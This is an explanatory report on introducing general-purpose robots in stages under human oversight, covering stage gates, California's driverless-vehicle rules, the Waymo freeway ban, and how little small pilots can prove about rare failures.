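# Human oversight and phased deployment of general-purpose robots in healthcare, logistics and defence

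## What general-purpose robots are and why they are introduced in stages

A general-purpose robot is a machine that can do many tasks in varied settings, including tasks that no one programmed it to do. Many are humanoids, with a head, two arms and usually two legs; others roll on wheels or walk on four legs. The humanoid shape is practical because people built doors, shelves and stairs to fit their own bodies, so a robot of roughly human build can work among them without alterations. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* makes this argument, but adds that other kinds of robot are often better at moving materials or repeating an assembly step.

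Companies and governments are introducing general-purpose robots into hospitals, warehouses and armed forces, usually in stages. They start with a few robots doing a few tasks while people stand by, then expand the robots' use as evidence comes in.

A welding arm in a car plant repeats one programmed motion until someone changes the program. Each car body arrives in the same position, and a fence keeps people out. An engineer tests the arm by running the motion, inspecting the weld and checking the fence, and the ten-thousandth cycle will look much like the tenth. Most robots at work today are still of this single-purpose kind, with around 5 million in use, according to Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) in *What “Safe Robot” Means*. By contrast, a robot that clears tables in a hospital canteen has to handle a different arrangement of items each time.

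### From a camera image to a movement

The newer machines get their flexibility from a robot foundation model, a large AI model that developers train on varied data so that a robot can interpret scenes and instructions. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and does research for Congress, illustrates this in *On the Horizon* (2026) with the example of a person telling a robot to bring a cup of coffee from the table.

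One way to build such a robot is to connect existing models. A vision-language model, trained on pictures and text, identifies a glass of soda and a cup of coffee in the camera image. A large language model, the type used in chatbots, then breaks the order into steps: pick up the cup, avoid the glass, carry the coffee over, and set it down within reach. A separate module turns each step into motor commands. The weak point is the handover between models, because "pick up the cup" doesn't specify how hard to grip, and the planning model may have no information that the cup is slipping or out of reach. Passing results between models also takes time, during which someone may take the cup away.

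A vision-language-action model combines these jobs. It takes the camera image and the words of the instruction and outputs a short movement, specifying how far to turn each joint and how tightly to close the hand. The motors carry out the movement, the camera supplies a new image, and the model runs again. Formally, the model is a function π that maps the current observation *o*ₜ and the instruction *ℓ* to the next action, *a*ₜ = π(*o*ₜ, *ℓ*). When the cup moves, *o*ₜ changes, so the robot's reach changes too.

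Developers first train such a model on a large, mixed collection of recordings of robots with different bodies doing different tasks, then on a modest amount of high-quality data for the particular job. GAO reports that robots running recent models have cleaned kitchens and bedrooms without being given the layout in advance. This is a real advance on the welding arm, but the training data are scarce compared with those for other AI. Stanford University compares the trillions of tokens (words or parts of words) used to train a language model with the roughly one million episodes in the largest robot datasets, where an episode is the full record of one attempt at a task. The units aren't directly comparable, but the gap is clearly large.

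The method also makes safety harder to judge. An engineer can read the code of a welding program, but can't read a trained model the same way because it is a very large set of numbers. GAO lists three problems that robot models share with other foundation models: nobody fully understands how they arrive at their outputs, their performance may drop in situations absent from the training data, and they may "hallucinate", which in a robot can mean detecting an object that isn't there or planning around it.

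### Why testing beforehand is not enough

GAO says it is impractical to test robots in every environment where they may work. One difficulty is that the tasks are open-ended. A hospital can check that a robot responds correctly to "bring water" and "clear the bed", but staff will phrase orders in ways no one tested, and the robot will eventually have to clear a bed with something unexpected in the sheets, such as a hearing aid.

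Varied surroundings make general-purpose robots harder to test. If a room varies in only ten respects, such as lighting, floor, clutter and the number of people, and each can take five values, there are 5¹⁰ combinations, or nearly 9.8 million. Testing one task in all of them, at a minute each, would take more than eighteen years. Simulation is much faster, but Stanford University cautions that simulated worlds often fail to reproduce the unpredictability of physical ones and favour the scenarios their builders prepared for. Simulations also need to be calibrated against a great deal of real data, which developers lack.

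GAO expects developers to update robot models regularly by retraining them as new data and algorithms become available. Retraining changes parameters that the model uses for many tasks, so an update that improves towel folding may also change how the robot grips a cup. Test results from before an update are still useful afterwards, but nobody can know exactly how useful without testing again.

A fleet adds a further difficulty, because every robot in it may run the same model. Two hundred robots can then make the same mistake for the same reason on the same day, which two human porters seldom do. If a certain scene triggers a dangerous movement and any one robot meets that scene once in 10,000 days, a single trial robot would run for about 27 years, on average, before meeting it. A fleet of 1,000 would meet it about every ten days. Each robot would respond in the same faulty way until someone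 fixed the model.

Ordinary error rates matter too. Rachman and colleagues point out that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended in 99% of them makes 100 mistakes a day. Most might be harmless, such as a dropped spoon or a second try at a door handle, but the error rate alone doesn't show how many are harmful.

When a fixed arm loses power, its brakes can hold it in place. A dynamically stable legged robot, which must keep moving its joints under power to stay upright, may fall over, and the person who pressed the stop button may be the one closest to it. A stop function for a walking robot therefore has to do more than cut the power, and standards writers have considered such robots separately from fixed arms. A broad wheeled base largely avoids the problem but can't climb stairs. GAO raises the related danger of a robot losing power while holding something heavy.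 It wants robots designed to hold large objects only in ways that would keep them from dropping if the power failed. Researchers told GAO that current work focuses more on performance than on this need.

### Accident, malfunction and misuse

People tend to group robot malfunctions, accidents and misuse together, which makes it harder to choose a remedy. A malfunction is a failure to work as designed, such as when a sensor dies or the perception software mistakes a hand for a towel. It may hurt no one, in which case it is at most a near miss. An accident is unintended harm, and it can happen without a malfunction. For example, a robot working exactly to specification can still back into a visitor who has just stepped behind it. Misuse is the use of a robot for a harmful or forbidden purpose, by its owner, an insider or someone who has taken control of it. A misused robot may be dangerous because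 it works as designed.

Repairs and retraining deal with malfunctions. If an accident happens without a malfunction, the operator needs to change the robot's operating limits, which are the tasks, places, speeds and loads it is allowed and the bystanders it may work near. To guard against misuse, the operator needs to control who can give the robot orders and have some way to notice bad orders.

Learned behaviour makes the line between malfunction and accident less clear than it was for the welding arm. If a robot told to clear a bed throws away the hearing aid, no part has broken and no one specified what it should have done. An early trial with a dozen trained staff will reveal malfunctions and some accidents, but very little misuse, because the operator chose the staff.

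### Stages, and people who can step in

In a phased deployment, the operator introduces the robot in stages, each with wider use than the last, and moves on only when evidence from the current stage supports it. At each decision point between stages, called a gate, the operator uses criteria set beforehand to decide whether to advance, stay or go back. A hospital might first have the robot carry linen through a service corridor at night, then do the same by day, and only much later let it into patients' rooms.

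These stages have a rough natural order. Stanford University reproduces a chart, adapted from the robot maker Agility Robotics, that sorts humanoid work by the dexterity and safety it demands. The easiest settings are structured industrial sites where the robot meets only objects and other equipment. Semi-structured sites with trained workers nearby come next, and the hardest settings are shops, eldercare and homes, where the robot meets the general public. This order is sensible because untrained people are harder to predict than objects, though Agility sells warehouse robots and so has an interest in a chart that starts with warehouses.

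While evidence is still being gathered, people guard against problems that have not yet come to light. Under step approval, which many writers call "human in the loop", the robot may not act until a person confirms the action. In an example from GAO, a robot could plan and carry out a pipeline repair alone, but its designer adds software that requires human confirmation at each step. Under supervision with override, or "human on the loop", the robot acts by itself while a person watches and can step in.

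Step approval and supervision each cover a gap in the other. Step approval lets a person stop a bad plan before the robot moves, but the person who approves "lift the tray" cannot tell that the grip will slip half a second later. It is also slow, and a nurse who must confirm every movement may save no effort compared with carrying the tray. A supervisor can catch the slip if they are looking and have time to react. Operators can therefore combine the two methods according to risk. GAO cites a study of a firefighting robot that might act on its own in low-risk tasks and wait for a human operator to decide on high-risk ones.

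Staged deployment and human oversight depend on each other. In an early stage, nobody has a good estimate of how often the robot fails, so people have to catch its failures. Each time a person stops, corrects or takes over from the robot, that intervention becomes evidence for deciding whether to move to the next stage. If interventions fall from forty a week to two, the operator has some reason to loosen supervision, but the drop is not conclusive because tired supervisors also intervene less.

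### Rules that follow the risk

GAO's chapter on general-purpose robotics is the closest thing to an official US statement of this approach. It would make oversight part of a wider framework for managing risk. The rules would specify which situations require a person, such as damage or incidents above some risk threshold, and how quickly that person must respond, up to immediate takeover. Reports and checkpoints would be more frequent when the risk is higher. GAO also wants rule-makers to consider what happens when the usual communication networks are down, which is when a disaster-response robot would be at work and a remote supervisor can do least. It suggests an observability framework, which is software that records what a robot did and helps explain why.

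The logic is hard to fault, but GAO names no risk threshold, which leaves most of the difficulty unresolved. Risk also depends on a robot's surroundings. The same machine with the same linen cart is a small hazard in an empty corridor and a larger one beside a patient on a walking frame. Someone has to set the threshold, and GAO expects agreement to be difficult because cutting-edge work adds uncertainty, which can widen the differences in knowledge and perspective among the people who would have to agree.

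The document carries modest weight. GAO drew on published literature and interviews with 11 experts across this and two unrelated technologies, and it looked ten years ahead. The example scenario covers infrastructure repair and disaster response, although GAO says the analysis extends to other uses. The document makes no recommendations. It describes the problem carefully, and GAO has no commercial interest in robots, but the document contains no evidence that risk-based oversight works.

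### How many there are, and what they do

The available counts cover only humanoids, so they miss many wheeled and four-legged machines. The fullest primary source is *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) by the market research firm Counterpoint Research, which counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026. On 4 December, DIGITIMES reported in *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) that the firm's newest figures were above 16,000 for the third quarter and above 38,000 for the first nine months.

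Counterpoint Research expects humanoid shipments for the year to exceed 50,000. Rachman and colleagues cite a projection of around 82,000, which now looks too high unless it uses a broader definition. To reach it, makers would have to ship some 44,000 humanoids in the last quarter, nearly three times as many as in the third.

Other firms count humanoid robot shipments differently. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) summarises data from the research company IDC, and *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (TechRepublic, 2026) covers data from Smart Analytics Global. The two largest makers, AgiBot and Unitree, are both Chinese.

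| First half of 2026 | All makers | AgiBot | Unitree | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterpoint Research | over 22,000 | about 9,700 | over 7,000 | over 60% performance, research and data collection |
| IDC, from Koetsier | nearly 25,000 | over 8,600 | roughly 5,000 | about 69% laboratories, classrooms, stages and government data centres |
| Smart Analytics Global, from TechRepublic | about 19,100 | about 8,400 | about 5,900 | growing use in workplaces |

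None of these firms counts robots in paid work. The closest available measure is the share shipped to customers who have a job for them. Counterpoint Research assigns 19% of shipments to service and guidance, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing and logistics, together about 8,000 robots. Subtracting robots for laboratories, stage performances and other such uses from IDC's total leaves a little under 8,000. So perhaps a third of new humanoids go to something like ordinary work. Based on Counterpoint's shares, only about 4,000 go to factories and warehouses. Counterpoint's release gives no share for hospitals or armed forces.

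Even these are generous estimates of useful labour, since a shipment to a factory may be for a pilot. They also leave out some robots that earn money, such as AgiBot's small X2, which Counterpoint Research says is popular in China's rental market for performances.

Outside China, shipments have been far smaller. In 2025, Apptronik, Figure AI and Agility Robotics had each shipped only tens of units, largely for pilot projects, and Tesla's humanoid was still in internal testing, according to IDC data reported by FutureFive Australia.

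The robots in data centres are there because training episodes are scarce. Developers typically collect humanoid data through teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance while the system records each movement. Many of the robots shipped so far are therefore producing training data for later ones.

The mix is changing quickly. IDC put the share for research, performance and data collection at 83.8% in 2025, and it has since fallen to 69%. DIGITIMES reports that most of the growth in the third quarter of 2026 came from shops, theme parks and public places. One park in southern China has had more than 300 AgiBot robots on duty for eight hours a day since 24 September, according to a rather promotional account in 紫牛新闻's *中国人形机器人上半年出货量占全球比重约77.9%，IDC 报告：智元出货规模与营收领先* (2026). The robots greet visitors and play table tennis with them, which is lighter work than lifting patients,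 but they do it among crowds of untrained strangers, the setting that Stanford University's chart puts last.

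## How a staged rollout works, from simulation to a full fleet

A staged rollout usually starts in simulation and a laboratory. The robots then work in a fenced pilot, and later near people under supervision. The rollout expands to several sites and a full fleet only after that. Drug developers do something similar when they test a new medicine on a few volunteers before giving it to thousands of patients.

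Operators need the later stages because success at a task is weak evidence that a robot is ready for work. In *Deployment intelligence for physical AI*, Panasonic researcher Ando separates capability evidence from deployment evidence. Capability evidence comes from benchmarks and shows whether a robot can do a task. Deployment evidence shows whether people can install the robot, recover it after a failure, update it and keep it within its limits at a real site. The paper is a proposal and presents no new data.

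A hospital group introducing a linen-carrying robot might plan its stages as follows. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Stage | Robots and places | Tasks | People nearby | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Virtual robots in a virtual hospital | Any | Simulated | Full |
| Laboratory | 1 or 2 robots in a test hall | Each task separately | Engineers | An engineer holds the stop button |
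| Fenced pilot | 3 robots in one closed store | Moving linen | None while a robot moves | Robot acts alone inside the fence |
| Supervised work near people | 3 robots in one corridor | Moving linen | Trained staff, later visitors | One supervisor per robot |
| Several sites | 30 robots in four hospitals | Linen, meals and waste | Staff, patients and visitors | One supervisor for several robots |
| Full fleet | 300 robots at all approved sites | All approved tasks | Anyone allowed in the building | Robot acts alone and staff help remotely |

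### What each stage reveals and what it hides

In simulation, developers can run the robot through thousands of corridors overnight, including events too dangerous to stage, such as a child running in front of the cart. They find planning errors, collisions with furniture and, after an update, tasks the robot can no longer do. Unpredictable human behaviour and physical contact are harder to simulate. Wet sheets, for example, are heavy and change shape, and a small error in the simulated cloth can make a bad grip look like a good one.

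Laboratory tests add real motors, cameras and sheets. Engineers can load the cart to its limit, cut the network or run the battery down. They will probably see many failures of touch, since GAO reports that force sensors in joints and pressure sensors in hands remain expensive or largely ineffective for tasks that need great force or a gentle touch. But the tests are easier than real work because the floor is clean, the runs are short, and the engineers know which instructions the robot handles well. They may also fix small faults without writing them down. Ando would therefore record the setup time and the number of calibration attempts before the first safe task.

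In a fenced pilot, the robot does one real job for whole shifts. The operator learns how often the robot breaks down, whether charging fits around the work and whether it can exchange data with the hospital's stock system, but learns almost nothing about safety near people. If nobody can enter the area while the robot moves, six months without an injury shows only that the fence keeps people away from it.

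Next, the operator removes the fence and stations a supervisor nearby. Staff leave trolleys in odd places, and visitors stop in front of the robot to film it. The supervisor protects them, but the results are harder to interpret because each time she stops the robot, nobody learns what it would have done next. Engineers can replay the recording in simulation to estimate whether it would have hit someone. Ando also warns about hidden labour by people such as an engineer who keeps restarting the robot, an operator who rewords failed instructions or a facilities manager who negotiates access before every run. A robot can have few collisions and still be useless without these people.

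Moving to several sites shows how much the robot's performance depended on the first one. Lifts, wireless coverage and staff routines differ between hospitals, and Ando notes that any of them can stop a delivery robot from scaling up even if it navigates corridors well. If interventions triple at the second hospital, the first hospital's results were partly due to its building. Early sites still make the robot look better than it would elsewhere, because their managers volunteered and the maker has probably sent its best engineers.

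A full fleet begins to expose rare faults, faults that affect many robots at once, and misuse by people the operator did not choose. Fewer people watch each robot, so a near miss in an empty corridor will go unnoticed unless the logs record it. A month with few reported incidents may therefore mean that the robots failed less often or only that people saw fewer of the failures.

### How to write a gate

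Operators set a gate's criteria before they see the results, because afterwards it is too easy to pick a threshold that the robot has already passed.

Before letting the linen robot out of its fenced store, a hospital might require 500 hours of operation, fewer than one intervention per 20 hours, no contact with a moving dummy in 200 staged crossings, and complete logs for every run. Without the 500-hour minimum, a robot could pass after one afternoon with no interventions. The hours also have to cover the right conditions, because 500 hours at night are little evidence of how the robot will perform on a busy morning. Even a well-chosen minimum cannot rule out rare failures.

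A good result on one criterion should not make up for a dangerous result on another. Ando proposes minimum scores for safety, security, governance, update readiness and awareness of operating limits, which a high task score cannot offset. In its simplest form, readiness is

Ψ = ∏ᵢ I(*s*ᵢ ≥ θᵢ) × Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*s*ⱼ

Here *s*ᵢ is the score on critical item *i* and θᵢ is the minimum for that item. I equals 1 if the robot reaches the minimum and 0 if it does not, so one failure makes the product zero. The sum on the right is a weighted average of the other scores, such as task success and cost. If a robot scores 0.95 on three ordinary items and 0.5 on safety, where the minimum is 0.9, a plain average of the four is 0.84, but Ψ is zero. Ando sets no thresholds for any industry, so operators must decide how strict to be, and acknowledges that nobody has yet shown at scale that such scores predict failures.

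Choosing what to count is also difficult. California used to make driverless-car companies report every disengagement, meaning every time the self-driving mode switched off. The California DMV dropped the count in its 2026 rules because, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the count mixed real failures with routine and precautionary takeovers and offered no meaningful insight into safety. A company now reports a test driver's takeover only if the driver was responding to a malfunction that kept the system from driving reliably. This is fairer to companies with cautious drivers, but it gives companies more room to decide which takeovers count. A robot operator could avoid the problem by logging all interventions, sorting them by cause afterwards and having an outsider check a sample.

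Anyone nearby should be able to pause a robot, but only a named person who is not responsible for sales or the project's deadline should be able to approve a restart. The hospital might pause every robot running the same software after an injury, a movement outside the permitted area or a loss of logs. If the same fault returns after a supposed fix, the robots should go back a stage. A small rise in interventions may only justify keeping them at the current stage for longer.

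### Which changes send a robot back a stage

Test results apply to the specific machine, software and place tested. Ando would test again after a change to the model, prompt, skill library, map or safety monitor, checking timing as well as success. An updated robot may complete just as many deliveries but stop more often or set off at a different moment, which matters to someone walking beside it.

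How far back in the rollout a robot should go after a change depends on what the change could affect. Retraining can alter every task, so a retrained model should return to simulation and the laboratory, then run on a few supervised robots before reaching the fleet. A new hand or a heavier battery changes forces and balance, so the robot needs laboratory tests and time behind the fence. A robot moved to a new building needs supervised work there. A replacement wheel of the same type needs only an inspection. Changes to a robot's standing instructions are harder to judge, because one new line may greatly affect its behaviour but look trivial to the person who typed it.

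Repeating every stage in full after every update would also delay safety fixes. A practical compromise is to run a fixed set of tests that includes every past failure, release the update to a few robots first and keep the old version ready to restore. Operators should practise restoring it, and Ando lists rollback success among the things to measure. However, a small first release offers limited protection, because ten robots running for ten days have only about a 1% chance of encountering a fault that occurs once in 10,000 robot-days.

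### California's permits for driverless cars

Driverless cars have the longest record of staged deployment among the public. California adopted its current rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026. The rules ended the state's ban on driverless vehicles weighing more than 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), according to *California Adopts Rules Allowing Testing And Deployment of Heavy-Duty AVs* (Mishra, 2026).

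Under the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company must first test its cars in controlled conditions that resemble the intended roads as closely as practicable. It can then apply for a permit to test on public roads with a trained driver at the wheel. After at least 50,000 miles in self-driving mode, it can apply to test without a driver. It may not charge passengers during either kind of testing.

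California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* governs the commercial stage. To deploy a car with no driver, a company needs another 50,000 miles of driverless testing, for a total of 100,000. Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles at each testing stage. The miles must be spread throughout the operational design domain, but the DMV sets no separate minimum for cars on freeways or at night.

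Companies also submit a description of their safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. They don't have to submit all the evidence, because the DMV judged that it could be too technical and voluminous. Inside Global Tech, a blog by lawyers at Covington, points out that the rules don't define "unreasonable risk". The department must therefore use its own judgement on this test, which is more important than the precise mileage requirement.

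Seven kinds of change require fresh approval and, for an ordinary car, another 25,000 test miles:

- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- an increase of more than 15 miles per hour in top speed
- a new geographic area
- removal of a restriction, such as one on driving in fog
- a new make or model of vehicle
- different days or hours of operation

The list does not include software updates, although the California DMV expects companies to issue them at least once a year or as safety requires. The DMV can suspend a company that deploys functions it did not disclose, but a retrained driving model can behave differently without gaining a new function. Using the same list for general-purpose robots would leave a larger gap, because one update can affect hundreds of tasks.

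A second regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), decides whether a driverless taxi company may charge fares. Its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) traces the expansion of Waymo's driverless taxi service. The CPUC approved paid driverless rides in San Francisco and part of San Mateo County in August 2023, in parts of the Los Angeles area in March 2024, and in San José in May 2025. In August 2026 it approved more of northern and southern California and a new vehicle.

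### Waymo's removal from the freeways

Waymo also tests in stages, starting with closed-course trials and moving to phased tests on public roads. By November 2026 it was offering freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

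The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways on 11 November. It cited an "imminent hazard", which its rules define as a condition likely enough to cause severe injury that the department should act before it finishes investigating. Waymo said nobody was hurt and there were no collisions on Route 101. Paoletto (2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*) reports that the DMV acted because cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrections and restrictions.

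Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May over the same kind of error. In June it filed a recall report describing more than a dozen entries into closed freeway work zones. It resumed service later in the year, but the November incidents suggest that whatever evidence it had for resuming was not enough. The DMV now wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. As of mid-November, it had given no timetable for a decision.

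The DMV's freeway restriction covers Waymo's permits for both commercial service and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). Waymo continued its city rides and its freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel. In effect, the DMV moved the company back to the first public-road stage on freeways while leaving it at the last stage on city streets.

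The DMV has no authority outside California, but Waymo paused freeway rides in its other markets too, saying it wanted to evaluate its performance. This was prudent, because driving software that misses a closure near San Francisco may well miss one in Phoenix.

Potter also reports Waymo's claim that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. That figure is relevant to whether the whole service should continue, but it is an average over all driving, so it cannot show that the cars handle freeway construction zones. The DMV did not let a good overall record make up for a specific failure in freeway safety, much as Ando would not for a critical item.

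The case also shows that operating limits depend on a machine recognising where they apply. A company can promise that its cars will stay out of construction zones, but it can't reliably keep that promise if the cars fail to recognise them. Similarly, a hospital robot programmed to stay out of occupied rooms would need to detect when a room is occupied.

### Gates run by sellers, buyers and regulators

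The seller knows most about the robot and can stop every unit at once, including where no regulator has acted, but it loses revenue when it does. Waymo called the November episodes "largely isolated incidents", while the DMV saw a recurring pattern. Both had reason to see the same events differently, and a seller that decided for itself whether to move to the next stage would have had only its own interpretation to go on.

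A buyer knows its building and has to deal with blocked corridors and injured staff, so it has reason to be careful. But it may have promised savings to its board, and a manager who championed the robot may not want to report that it needs constant help. The buyer also depends on the seller to explain faults and may not hear about failures at other customers' sites. A contract can help by giving the buyer access to logs, notice of updates, reports of serious incidents elsewhere and the right to pause without penalty.

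A regulator doesn't sell robots and can hold competing companies to the same minimum standards. But it still relies heavily on company data, and industry comments shaped several of California's final rules. Officials may also be too cautious because the public blames them for accidents, or too lenient because politicians want investment.

Splitting oversight between regulators can leave some concerns with no regulator clearly responsible for them. San Diego's transit agency objected to Waymo's expansion partly because stalled cars could block buses and trolley tracks, and cited the San Francisco power outage of December 2025. CPUC staff ruled that the objection fell outside their review and that safe operation on the road was the DMV's responsibility, but they separately asked Waymo how it would protect riders during major disruptions. Companies in California must notify local authorities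 before deployment, but cities cannot veto it.

None of the three should control a gate alone. Each should be able to stop the robots within its own reach, and the seller should have to convince someone else before restarting them after a serious failure.

### The case for going faster

If Waymo's figure of 82% is right, delaying its cars' arrival on a road where they perform that well means more injuries. When the company sought its latest expansion, the 29 supporting responses to the CPUC included letters from Mothers Against Drunk Driving and groups representing blind people, who cannot drive themselves. The CPUC took six weeks to approve the 2024 expansion and under eight weeks to approve the 2025 one, but more than six months in 2026.

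This argument is strong for a machine with a good record in the setting concerned. It is much weaker for a new humanoid, because the safety benefit is what the trial is supposed to establish. The trade-off can be written roughly as

*q* × *L* > *B*

where *q* is the chance that another month of trials will reveal a serious fault in time to fix it, *L* is the loss this would prevent and *B* is the benefit given up by waiting. If *B* is $100,000 and *L* is $5 million, another month is worthwhile when *q* is above 2%. Money is a crude measure of injury, but the inequality does show why a trial shouldn't continue forever. As clean months accumulate, *q* usually falls, and eventually the operator should either expand or change the trial so that it can reveal something new.

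Rare failures appear only at scale, so another objection to staging is that a small pilot just postpones them. But fleet size also affects how often a failure recurs before anyone can fix it. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 robot-days and engineers need 30 days to find the cause and stop the affected robots, a fleet of 1,000 will produce about three more failures in that time on average, while a fleet of 100 will produce 0.3. Growing the fleet in steps limits repeat failures if someone notices the first one, but it cannot protect anyone harmed by that first failure.

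Companies also worry that rivals will not wait. CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* describes how the state fell behind Texas and Arizona, which already had rules for testing and deploying driverless trucks. A regulator can solve part of this problem by making every company in its market meet the same conditions. California's new rules replaced a ban, so the staged process gave driverless-truck companies a way to enter the state's market. An executive at one of them, Kodiak AI, welcomed the rules for allowing innovation to proceed.

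The reply is less convincing across borders. California cannot slow a competitor in Texas, and no single country can slow every maker of humanoids. Staging can still benefit a company if customers and insurers value the evidence, or if a rival's accident makes them wary of untested machines. But where being first brings a lasting advantage, a careful company may lose business to a careless one, even if it improves its gates.

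## How much a pilot can prove about rare failures

When a pilot ends without a serious injury, the operator learns only that such injuries are not very common. How low a rate the operator can infer depends mostly on how many hours the robots worked, and those hours are nearly always too few to show that serious harm is rare.

### The rule of three

Suppose a robot causes serious injuries at a constant rate of λ per hour, and that an injury in one hour makes an injury in another neither more nor less likely. The number of injuries in *n* hours then follows the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events:

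P(*k* injuries) = exp(−λ*n*) × (λ*n*)ᵏ / *k*!

The chance of a clean record (*k* = 0) is exp(−λ*n*). The 95% upper limit is the rate λ at which that chance is 5%. Setting exp(−λ*n*) = 0.05 gives λ*n* = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so the limit is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

If one person is injured, the operator adds the chances of zero and one injury. With *m* = λ*n*, setting this sum to 0.05 gives exp(−*m*)(1 + *m*) = 0.05, so *m* ≈ 4.7. For two injuries, exp(−*m*)(1 + *m* + *m*²/2) = 0.05, so *m* ≈ 6.3.

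The limit means that if the true failure rate were any higher, a pilot of this length would have no failures less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the robot has a 95% chance of being that safe, and it isn't an estimate of the true rate, which may be far lower.

Suppose a hospital group runs ten linen-carrying robots for 2,000 hours each, or 20,000 hours in all, and has no serious injuries. The upper limit is 3/20,000, or 150 injuries per million hours. If the true rate is one per million hours, the expected number of injuries in the pilot is 0.02, so the chance of seeing any is about 2%. The group then buys 1,000 robots and runs each for 2,000 hours a year, or 2 million hours in all. At the true rate, they would seriously injure about two people a year. At the upper limit, they would injure 300. A pilot with no serious injuries is compatible with either rate.

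| Serious injuries in the pilot | 95% upper limit | Limit after 20,000 hours | Hours needed to show a rate below one per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 150 per million hours | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 237 per million hours | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 315 per million hours | 6.3 million |

Ten robots would take 150 years to work 3 million hours. The full fleet would take 18 months, but by then the hospitals would have exposed their patients to the risk they wanted to rule out. A robot with a true injury rate of one per 10 million hours, ten times better than required, would still have about a 26% chance of failing the test by injuring someone during the 3 million hours.

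### Small trials of ordinary tasks

The same problem affects tests of everyday skills, where researchers count trials instead of hours. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot models, calculates that a robot with 20 successes in 20 attempts may have a true success rate as low as 83.2%. *RoboLab* (2026) reports that with ten trials per task, the margin of error is about 30 percentage points either way when the robot succeeds half the time, and recommends at least 100 trials for conclusions about a single task. Distinguishing a robot with a 60% success rate from one with a 70% rate takes about 356 trials of each, at the usual 95% confidence and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

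Many published results don't allow even this check. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 papers on robot hands and found that only 70 gave the number of trials behind a success rate.

According to calculations in *CORE-RL* (2026), a tester needs 45 attempts with no failures, 77 with one or 105 with two to show with 90% confidence that a robot fails in under 5% of attempts. This test is practical to run but weak, because a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day could pass it and still fail nearly 500 times a day.

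Newer statistical methods reduce the amount of testing needed. Under an ordinary fixed-size test, an evaluator who keeps checking the results and stops when they look good will pass too many bad robots. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) presents a sequential test that lets the evaluator check repeatedly and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. It needed up to 70% fewer trials than standard methods when comparing two robot policies (the trained models that choose a robot's actions). Part of the saving came from scoring how far each attempt got instead of only whether it succeeded. Such a saving is useful for comparing policies on a task like folding towels, but it helps much less with serious injuries, because cutting 3 million hours of testing by 70% still leaves 900,000 hours.

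### Hours that count for less

The rule of three assumes that pilot hours resemble the hours that follow. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, said that a similar calculation for driverless cars holds only "under the same range and frequency of conditions". Suppose the linen robots worked mostly at night and met visitors in only 2,000 of their 20,000 hours. Only those 2,000 hours count towards the limit for injuries to visitors, which is 3/2,000, or 1,500 per million hours with visitors present.

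Running robots side by side can also make the evidence look larger than it is. *Physical AI* warns that trials may be correlated because they share equipment, operators or a continuous run. If all ten robots depend on one hospital network, a year-long pilot tests them against only one year of network outages. For faults that outages trigger, the operator again has closer to 2,000 hours of evidence than 20,000.

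Waymo's driverless taxis had a shared fault of this kind. The school district in Austin, Texas, listed 19 occasions in one school year when the taxis illegally passed its school buses, according to The Robot Report. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 to correct the software, Autonomous Vehicle International reported. Another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The US National Transportation Safety Board is investigating that incident and lists it in *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*.

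The recall also shows why an update should reset at least part of the count. Hours from before a fix are weak evidence that the fix works, and a retrained model may have new faults. If the hospital's supplier updates the robots every month, each version runs for about 1,700 hours of the pilot, and the strict limit for the latest one is about 1,800 injuries per million hours. Discarding all the older evidence is usually too harsh, since the motors, brakes and most of the behaviour may be unchanged, but nobody has a formula for how much of it to keep. A cautious operator would report figures for both the whole pilot and the current version.

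### Failures that supervisors catch

During a pilot, people stop some failures before they cause harm. If the robot has *f* dangerous failures per million hours and people catch a share *c* of them, then

observed harm = *f* × (1 − *c*)

Suppose the linen robots cause one serious injury per million hours when attentive supervisors catch 95% of dangerous failures. The robots must therefore fail dangerously 20 times per million hours. When the hospital group expands, each supervisor watches more robots, and the share of failures caught, *c*, falls from 0.95 to 0.5. Serious injuries rise from 20 × 0.05 = 1 to 20 × 0.5 = 10 per million hours. The fleet of 1,000 now seriously injures about 20 people a year instead of two, although the robots fail no more often than before.

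Logging every caught failure is of limited help. At a rate of 20 dangerous failures per million hours, the pilot would have 0.4 on average, so about two such pilots in three would have none to log.

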